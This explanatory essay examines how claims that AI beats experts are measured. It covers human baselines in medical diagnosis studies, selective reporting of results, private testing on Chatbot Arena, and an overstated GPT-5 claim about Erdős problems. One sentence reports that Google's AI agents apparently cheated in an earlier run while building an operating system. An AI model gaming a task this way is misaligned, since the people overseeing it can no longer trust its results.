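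These results are some evidence of judgment, because they depended on choosing a promising approach from many. For the Riemann hypothesis, though, Alpöge made some of those choices himself. He described guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof shows that Claude can contribute to mathematical judgment at the highest level, but it doesn't show how well Claude would have chosen alone.

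Mathematics also has a way of checking answers that most fields lack. Lean can reject a bad step however convincing it looks. As Yates (2026) noted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement, people then mainly have to confirm that the code states the right theorem. They don't have to follow the argument, and at present they probably couldn't. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it unreadable, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. A bank that asked the same model whether to lend to the baker would have no program to check the answer, and it couldn't tell from the proof how often the model would be wrong.

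## What do studies that find AI better than experts compare?

When no program can check the answers, researchers usually test an AI system's judgment by giving experts the same problems and comparing the results. They call the experts' measured performance the human baseline. News stories about AI beating doctors tend to give one number for each side. The gap between those numbers depends on the AI and on which doctors took part, what resources they could use and how their answers were marked.

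### What a fair comparison needs

Studies should compare AI with the people who would otherwise do the work. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested AI models on an exam in prenatal diagnosis. The models matched or beat a mid-career physician overall, but on questions that described a patient, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. The first comparison might be the only relevant one for a clinic without a chief physician, while the second would matter more to a teaching hospital.

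A study also has to test enough experts. Two doctors could both happen to be unusually good or bad, and testing them on more patients wouldn't reveal this.

A fair comparison gives the AI and the experts the same cases and the same information about them. The experts should also have their usual tools, unless the study is meant to measure what they can do from memory. A doctor at work looks up drug doses and asks colleagues about odd rashes. A study that doesn't allow this can make the AI's lead look larger than the benefit a hospital would get from using it.

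The marking can also favor one side. Graders who know which answers came from a machine may mark them more harshly or more generously, so graders should not know the source of an answer. The same graders should mark both sets of answers at about the same time, since two people can apply one marking scheme differently.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination* comes close to meeting these conditions. It compared ChatGPT with 153 physicians on the same 120 multiple-choice questions from Poland's national specialty exam in cardiology in spring 2025. GPT-5 got 79.2% right and the physicians averaged 72.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The physicians' scores are a good baseline for an exam, but answering multiple-choice questions is different from cardiologists' daily work.

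In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist from research on measurement and applied it to 115 human baselines in AI evaluations. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, despite frequent claims that models are "super-human". Readers who don't know who took part in a baseline can't tell whether it is sound.

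The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) describes better documentation for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, developers who compare an AI with people should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why.

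### One model, six experiments

Doctors have tested diagnostic programs on difficult written cases since the 1950s. The most ambitious recent comparison is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026). It reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering. The first five tested a preview version from September 2024 on written cases.

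The first experiment used 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes puzzling real cases to teach doctors. The model listed possible diagnoses for each case. The right one was on its list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. Physicians in an earlier study had worked through 101 of the same cases and scored lower overall than the model. Memorized answers probably don't explain the model's success, because it scored 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It also chose the right next test in 87.5% of the cases where it made sense to ask for one.

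The second experiment measured how well the model explained its reasoning on 20 teaching cases, each in four stages. It got a perfect score for 78 of 80 explanations, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians and 16 of 72 for doctors in training. But it was not significantly better than either group at listing the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss.

The third experiment produced the most quoted result. It tested management, which means deciding what to do next for a patient, on five cases. The model's median score was 89%. In an earlier trial on the same cases, physicians scored 34% with ordinary resources such as web search and 41% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%.

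The fourth used six unpublished diagnostic cases, to avoid testing the model on cases from its training data. The model scored 97%, and physicians with ordinary resources scored 74%. Because there were only six cases, the estimate of the model's lead was very uncertain, ranging from slightly below zero to 41 points.

In the fifth, the model estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. The researchers compared its estimates for five cases with those of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The model did about as well as GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's. In a heart case, the model was clearly better than GPT-4 and the clinicians at interpreting a test result.

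The sixth experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The researchers gave o1 and two senior internal medicine physicians the text of each record as it stood at three moments: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after the emergency physician's evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and the two physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses per record, and two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When the researchers asked these graders to guess who had written each list, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

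The table shows how often each list contained the right diagnosis or a very close one, with the number of patients in brackets.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

This was the fairest of the six comparisons, because both sides had the same information and the same blinded graders. Its main weakness is that it compared the model with only two doctors. The better of the two beat the other by four to seven patients, so a different pair could have changed the model's lead considerably. Both were also internists, while emergency physicians normally make these decisions.

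The experiment included only patients whom the hospital had admitted, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). The experiment therefore can't show how often the model would suggest a serious illness in someone who was well enough to go home.

The earlier version also reports that by the time of admission, the records contained the treating doctors' own assessment of the patient and their plan. The model and the two physicians could all read this assessment, which may be one reason their scores rose and moved closer together. The model's 81.6% is therefore partly due to the treating doctors' work.

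### How far apart are 89% and 34%?

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd reproduces a letter to *Science* that criticizes the paper, especially its management result. One objection is that the marking scheme rewarded long answers. A question about a patient who was losing weight offered 19 points for 22 possible steps and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong ones. A scan of the abdomen earned one point, and so did asking whether the patient could afford enough food. If every step were worth a point, a doctor who named only the eight most useful would get less than half the marks.

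Such marking can be lenient. In one of the journal cases, the patient turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The graders marked the plan "helpful", one step below full marks. In a hospital, running all those tests would be very expensive and could hurt the patient.

Length is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-4 can also write long lists and it scored 42% under the same scheme. But GPT-4's marks, like the physicians', came from the earlier trial. Another of allenlimd's objections is that five of the six experiments compared the model with people whom other researchers had tested. In the management experiment, different graders had marked the two sides. If the earlier graders were stricter, both the physicians and GPT-4 would look worse than they were. The researchers could have checked this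 by shuffling some of the old answers in with the new ones and marking them all together.

The letter overstates some of its points. In a summary above the letter, allenlimd writes that the physicians answered different cases from the model, but in the management experiment both answered the same five. The letter also counts the six unpublished cases among those where AI's advantage was "small or absent", although the estimated advantage there was 20 points. Six cases are too few to confirm or rule out a lead of that size.

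allenlimd also points out that o1's lead in the emergency cases shrank as information accumulated. It did shrink by admission, from nine patients to two against one physician and from 13 to nine against the other. But it hardly changed between triage and the emergency physician's evaluation, and against the second physician it grew. A model that is most useful when little is known about a patient could still be valuable, since that is when doctors are most likely to go wrong.

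Brodeur and colleagues had already conceded part of this criticism. They wrote that carefully prepared cases may overstate how well AI handles messy records, and that the model's gains were not robust on the cannot-miss diagnoses or the six unpublished cases. They tested the model only on text, while doctors also look at scans and notice how distressed a patient is. They called the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly decide who needs care first, what to do immediately and whom to admit, rather than make a final diagnosis. They also dropped the word "superhuman" from the published paper, after using it in the title and throughout the earlier version.

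The authors were similarly cautious in interviews. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), co-author Adam Rodman stressed that the model handled messy emergency data, but thought it probably would not have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Co-author Raj Manrai said the findings did not support replacing doctors, "despite what some companies are likely to say".

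The emergency result holds up best against these objections. Working from text from early in a hospital visit, o1 suggested the right diagnosis more often than two experienced internists did. The management result, 89% against 34%, probably reflects a real lead too, because marking would have to be extremely strict or lenient to produce the whole 55-point gap. But the size of that lead is unknown, and these scores are a poor estimate of it.

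### Doctors without books or colleagues

AI had an even larger lead in Microsoft's best-known comparison. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI system began with two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until ready to name a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answered each request, and invented a plausible result if the original doctors had never run the test. A second model judged the diagnosis.

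Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another looks for reasons the top one might be wrong, and another objects to expensive tests that would add little. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 on its own suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests.

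With o3 as its underlying model, MAI-DxO was right in 80% of cases, or 85.5% in its most thorough configuration. The 21 physicians averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. Most of the lead came from o3, which scored 78.6% without the panel, although its tests cost much more in total.

The physicians had a median of 12 years in practice but had to work without search engines, chatbots or other outside help. This rule kept them from looking up the cases and answers online, but it also took away resources that doctors use every day. All the physicians were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and they spent about 12 minutes on each case.

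Nori and colleagues acknowledged that no single doctor could be expected to master such a range of cases, and asked whether AI should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital team. The right comparison depends on the decision being made. In a remote clinic, the alternative to AI may be one generalist, though one who can consult books. In a city hospital, it is a generalist who can call a cancer specialist, a baseline the study did not include.

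Later results show how much the rules mattered. In October 2026 *Science* published a new version of the work, in which MAI-DxO was right about 83% of the time and physicians who could look things up were right about 36% of the time, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). Microsoft had earlier claimed that its system was four times as accurate as physicians. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) gives the new claim as "more than twice" as accurate.

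| | AI | Physicians | Lead in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, physicians without outside help | 80% | 20% | 60 | 4.0 |
| 2026, physicians allowed to look things up | 83% | 36% | 47 | 2.3 |

Access to reference material may not explain the whole rise, because the two groups of physicians could have differed in other ways. A lead of 47 points is still very large, and someone who dismissed the original result because of its weak baseline would have been wrong about which side was ahead.

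Neither version shows how the system would do in an ordinary practice. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the AI would find a disease that wasn't there. Most people who see a family doctor with a headache don't have a brain tumor, and a system that did very well on rare diseases might send too many of these patients for scans.

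### What happens when patients ask the questions

In all these experiments, a doctor or researcher had already described the patient's situation in writing. Members of the public have to do this themselves when they consult a chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Each of 1,298 people in the UK imagined being the patient in one or two of them, then chose among five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

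The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on web searches or their own knowledge. That group was a better baseline than people with no help, because the comparison shows what a chatbot adds to what people already have.

When given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

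| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks to a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked for the missing details, because patients often don't know which ones matter. Tests that supply a finished case leave out that interview. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and interview matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

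The second loss was larger, since about half of the participants' final answers left out a relevant condition even when the chatbot had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were right, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The chatbots could also give inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

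The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, the control group would have succeeded about 47% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what action to take, which matters more to a patient, and about 43% of all answers on this were right. The models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so the 94.9% figure did not measure how good their advice was.

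Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Bean, Payne and colleagues found several cases where a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people who consulted it about that condition succeeded. When they had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

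The models were already old when the results appeared, because the experiment ran from August to October 2024. One of the researchers wrote in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. The evidence for this is mixed:

- In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems. But all three sometimes understated how urgent a case was, and all made major safety errors.
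- ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for medical questions, had significant limitations in telling how quickly people with acute problems needed care, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. That study used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations.
- Part of the problem may lie in such tests. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tried GPT-5.2 and other recent models with exam-style instructions and with messages like those a patient would write, and found that the format affected how often they seemed to fail.

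These studies measure what the models write, but the largest loss in the 2024 experiment came later, when people decided what to believe. Newer models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss, but the second would shrink only if people became better at recognizing the right suggestion or the models made fewer wrong ones.

### Eight comparisons with doctors

A supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a July 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists the eight main comparisons between AI and physicians. AI scored higher in all eight. The table below gives one result from each. For the *Science* paper by Brodeur and colleagues, the table uses the emergency cases at triage and the better of the two physicians.

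| Task | Physicians in the study | Physicians alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six written cases | 50 | 74% | 92% |
| Management, five written cases | 92 | 35.7% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis of difficult journal cases | 20 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Diagnosis by text chat with actors | 20 | 66% | 78% |
| The same, with images and documents | 19 | 68% | 80% |
| Management plans for actors, first visit | 21 | 72% | 95% |
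| Emergency cases at triage | 2 | 55.3% | 67.1% |
| Simulated emergency records | 10 | 78.1% | 87.8% |

The other leads range from 8 to 23 points, so the 55-point lead in the management experiment looks exceptional, especially since the second row of the table covers the same five cases. In that row, GPT-4 led physicians by 8 points. The o1 preview later led the same physicians by 55. The newer model may be that much better, but the lead could also have grown because the second set of graders was more generous.

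The eight studies are not fully independent. Brodeur and colleagues took physicians' scores from the first three studies in the table, so an unusually poor performance by one group of doctors could have affected several results. The 20 physicians from the third study also appear to be the baseline in a comparison that Medical Economics described in August 2026, in which o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of cases and the physicians did so in 15.9%. Reusing a baseline saves money, but it repeats any mistake in the baseline each time a new model is compared with it.

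The studies also share limits that tend to favor AI. In the three with actors, physicians had to type to their patients, which they rarely do at work and chatbots always do. They couldn't examine anyone or hear a cough. Most of the other studies used cases that someone had tidied up. The last study comes closer to hospital work. Its system, MIRA, had a simulated medical record and could choose from more than 85,000 actions, such as tests and prescriptions, according to The Next Web. But it did best on conditions with clear test results, and what its patients said came from summaries doctors wrote when the real patients left hospital.

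All eight studies also tested models that companies have since replaced, because careful studies take years to run and publish. The Decoder noted that MIRA and Google's system for management plans ran on models already outdated when the results appeared. Today's systems would probably do better against the doctors, so someone who judged AI by these figures might underestimate it.

In the first three studies, some physicians also worked with the AI. They scored 76%, 43.0% and 51.7%, higher than physicians alone but lower than the AI alone. Doctors who reject good advice and accept bad advice would produce this pattern. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that researchers should measure such teams rather than ask whether AI can beat people unaided. That would suit most hospitals, which are deciding whether to give doctors an AI system, not whether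 to dismiss them. But if the AI alone keeps scoring higher than the team, hospitals will also need to know what the doctor adds.

Diagnosis scores leave out much of what doctors do, and the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also lists benchmarks that cover more of it. SCT-Bench tests whether a model revises its assessment by the right amount when new information conflicts with the old. PhysicianBench sets long tasks in patients' records. For NOHARM, specialists rated the possible actions in 100 real cases in which family doctors asked for advice. Across 31 models, recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's safety was only moderately related to its medical knowledge. A test of whether AI surpasses doctors would have to measure harm as well as diagnosis, and doctors would have to answer the same requests, because their advice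 sometimes harms people too.

It would also have to involve real patients, which researchers have started to do. Google's diagnostic chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at a hospital clinic, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety, although they made corrections or additions to up to six of them. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether doctors would have done better or worse. Microsoft also plans to let real patients use MAI-DxO at an American medical center, 凤凰网 reported. That study could provide the baseline that the eight comparisons lack if it includes doctors who see similar patients with their usual tools, and if Microsoft publishes the result whoever does better.

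## How do reported successes differ from the full record?

Microsoft, like any company that tests its own system, can see the result before deciding whether to publish it. Selective reporting means publishing or repeating favorable results more often than unfavorable ones. It can lead people to overestimate AI even if every published result is true.

Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model that reads contracts. It tests them on five sets of contracts, releases the version with the best scores, and advertises only its results on the three sets where it beat lawyers. At the launch, the company shows a contract in which the model found a hidden clause, but leaves out several in which the model missed one. A newspaper then reports that AI reads contracts better than lawyers. The company hasn't invented any numbers, but the newspaper's readers don't know about the other nine versions,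 the other two sets or the missed clauses.

### The best of ten

Choosing the version with the best score is enough to inflate that score. Suppose all ten versions are equally good and would get 80% right on an endless test. On a real test, luck moves each score up or down, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall between 78% and 82%. The company publishes only the highest:

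expected best score = true score + standard deviation × expected largest of *n* random draws

The draws come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Versions tested | Expected largest draw | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 84.0% |

With ten versions, the published score is about 3 points too high on average. If lawyers score 82% on the same test, the company can announce that its model beats them, even though every version is worse than the lawyers. A second test of the winning version would probably expose the mistake, because the luck that raised its first score would not carry over.

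Versions usually differ in quality too, so some of the winner's lead is real. If true accuracy also varied between versions with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten would score about 4.4 points above the average version, and about half of that lead would be skill. Testing many versions is therefore a sensible way to choose a product, but the company shouldn't advertise the score it used to choose.

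### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, and the differences between scores correspond roughly to how often voters prefer one model to another:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

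A model that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of its contests, and one that leads by 11 points about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena under false names and published only the score of the one they chose. In early 2025, Meta tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The researchers found no private tests by university laboratories.

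To see how much a company could gain, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated choosing among many versions, but their paper inconsistently reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

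LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expected even that to disappear as new votes came in. It said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published its rules in March 2024.

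LMArena also objected that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error, so they didn't show a real difference. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher score benefits from this kind of luck. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they were ordinary 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, enough to pass several competitors but not to turn a poor model into a leading one.

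Private testing also gives companies voters' questions, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that a language model judges that test, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote.

Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena had an interest in defending its own site. But both sides agreed that private testing was common. LMArena itself has counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside about 400 public models.

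More votes also can't fix a leaderboard score earned by a different model from the one released, as happened with Llama 4. Meta entered a special version designed to please voters, and the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The special version may have deserved its score, but the ordinary version that people downloaded scored significantly worse when it joined the leaderboard, according to The Decoder.

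Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Arena also promises to remove a model from the leaderboard if the released version differs from the one people tried in a public preview. These rules reduce the effect of luck and make it harder to substitute another model. But companies may still test several versions, and Arena sends the results only to them, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently.

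### Choosing the test, the example and the paper

A company can also choose which tests to report. Suppose model A beats model B by 13 points on one test and loses to it by 2 points on each of four others. A's average is one point higher, so its maker can call it the best model, although most users would be better off with B. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* looked at ten benchmarks and found that in more than half of the comparisons between top models, the leader's advantage was too small to matter, inconsistent across tasks, or dependent on one of the datasets.

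Demonstrations leave out even more than test scores do. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents (programs that work through long tasks by themselves) had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google also mentioned an earlier run in which the agents seemed to cheat, but not how many runs there had been, so readers couldn't tell how often the agents would succeed. It did not release the prompt, the code or the agents' records, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online. Rabanser and colleagues still accepted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck.

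Scientific publication can hide failures in the same way, because AI can write papers cheaply. If a weak paper had, say, a 10% chance of acceptance at a conference, someone who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9²⁰). Reviewers do disagree a great deal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

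The acceptance of an AI-written paper is better evidence of the system's ability when the researchers say how many papers they submitted. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop rather than a main conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. A reader who knows about all three can see that the system succeeded once in three tries.

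### Ten problems that GPT-5 hadn't solved

Claims about a result can also grow as people repeat them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists hundreds of problems left by Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, OpenAI staff were using GPT-5 to search for papers about these problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts how a modest first post led to another by the mathematician Mark Sellke, who wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more.

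Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom's site listed the problems as "open", but that meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which people had already solved them. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported, and Weil deleted it.

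The correction came within days because Bloom knew the problems and anyone could read the papers. Olson (2025) then exaggerated the correction, writing in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". That makes the search sound like plagiarism, but finding solutions that the keeper of the list had missed is useful work.

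AI did solve open problems soon after this episode. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) was describing answers to Erdős's problems as AI's greatest mathematical successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that AI or people relying heavily on it solved within a few months.

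These successes are real, but a list of solved problems doesn't show how many other problems AI systems tried and failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They built a test to measure the success rate. Bloom chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, and five AI systems each had $300 of computing per problem to find a proof that software could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

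That rate is itself a biased measure of AI's ability, because Bloom chose the problems partly for their difficulty and the list excluded every problem that AI had already solved. A budget of $300 is also small for a famous problem. But two solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve are impressive, and a reader who knows about the 66 failures won't expect AI to solve the next one on request.

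### Don't failures make news too?

Selective reporting would matter less if journalists were as eager to report AI's failures as its successes, and they do report some failures. Weil's mistake became a Bloomberg column, and stories about chatbots giving dangerous advice are common. Someone who follows only such stories may think AI is much worse than it is.

Failures are most likely to make news, though, when they embarrass someone or cause harm. Bloom's correction made news because an executive had already announced a success. If GPT-5 had searched for solutions and found none, there would have been no announcement to correct.

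Research on the overall balance of press coverage is limited and mostly old. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that nearly 60% of articles about AI in major British news outlets were about companies' products, plans or announcements. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz found that 30 years of *New York Times* coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI had grown. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and coverage may be more critical now. They also measured topic and tone, which don't show whether the press favors successes. To find that out, researchers would have to start with a complete set of results, good and bad, and see which ones reporters chose.

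### When the claim is false

US regulators have acted against companies for making false claims about AI, which goes further than reporting only favorable results. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000. One of them, Delphia, had told clients that its AI used their personal data to choose investments, which the SEC found was untrue.

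In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, brought a case over an accuracy claim that depended on the choice of test. Workado sold a program for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general writing found an accuracy of 53%, barely better than a coin toss. The FTC said the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado marketed it for many other kinds of writing with the same 98% figure.

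Workado settled, and the FTC made its order final in August 2025. The order bars the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence and notify customers. Such orders normally last 20 years, but the commission can withdraw them, as it did in December 2025 with its order against Rytr. That case concerned software that could write fake reviews, not a false claim of accuracy.

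These penalties probably do little to stop selective reporting. American law also forbids misleading omissions, but a regulator would have to find out about the unpublished tests and show that leaving them out deceived customers. It is much easier to prove that a 98% claim is false than to prove that a true score was the best of 27.

### From one success to another

Selective reporting does more damage if people take success at one task as evidence about other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people make this inference. Participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task, including law, arithmetic and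 moral philosophy.

For most pairs of questions chosen at random, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimates of whether it would get the other right. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, would be little evidence of a model's ability to do arithmetic. But answers to related questions could mislead people. After seeing a correct answer to an economics problem, they became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, and Llama 2 then got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked players who swapped positions in a soccer match, but failed when the question changed slightly.

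People are usually right to generalize this way about other people, because almost anyone who can do economics can add. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* doesn't establish that people misjudge AI because they generalize about it in the same way, but other evidence supports this explanation. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for a language model.

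This habit can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, so its user learns to give it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind, and its user assumes it can do all math. If that user asks equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of the answers will be wrong, while the weaker model makes no mistakes.

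To find out whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a program to predict people's estimates and compared its predictions with eight models' answers. They scored each case by

*y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the person's predicted confidence, and *α* is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when both mattered equally, scoring 0.569 after the researchers put the results on a scale from 0 to 1. It came last when a wrong answer mattered 99 times as much, as it might for someone who wants to be 99% sure before relying on a model. But the differences there were tiny, from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model, Alpaca. The result is better evidence that a stronger model doesn't automatically solve the problem than that it makes it worse.

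The experiment also found that participants were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one, with predicted chances of 46% and 32%. Companies that hide failures therefore withhold the evidence more likely to change people's minds. However, all the models are now old, and participants saw single answers, not news stories. The experiment didn't test whether learning that AI had proved a famous theorem would affect people's trust in its advice on a divorce.

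### Are checkable and open-ended tasks drifting apart?

Such a leap would be especially risky if AI were improving mainly at tasks whose results are easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main concern is whether AI can automate AI research, but the argument matters for public opinion too. A proof or a program that passes its tests is a clearer success to announce than a business plan or a research idea. If the chasm is real, the best-known successes are weak evidence of AI's judgment on open-ended tasks.

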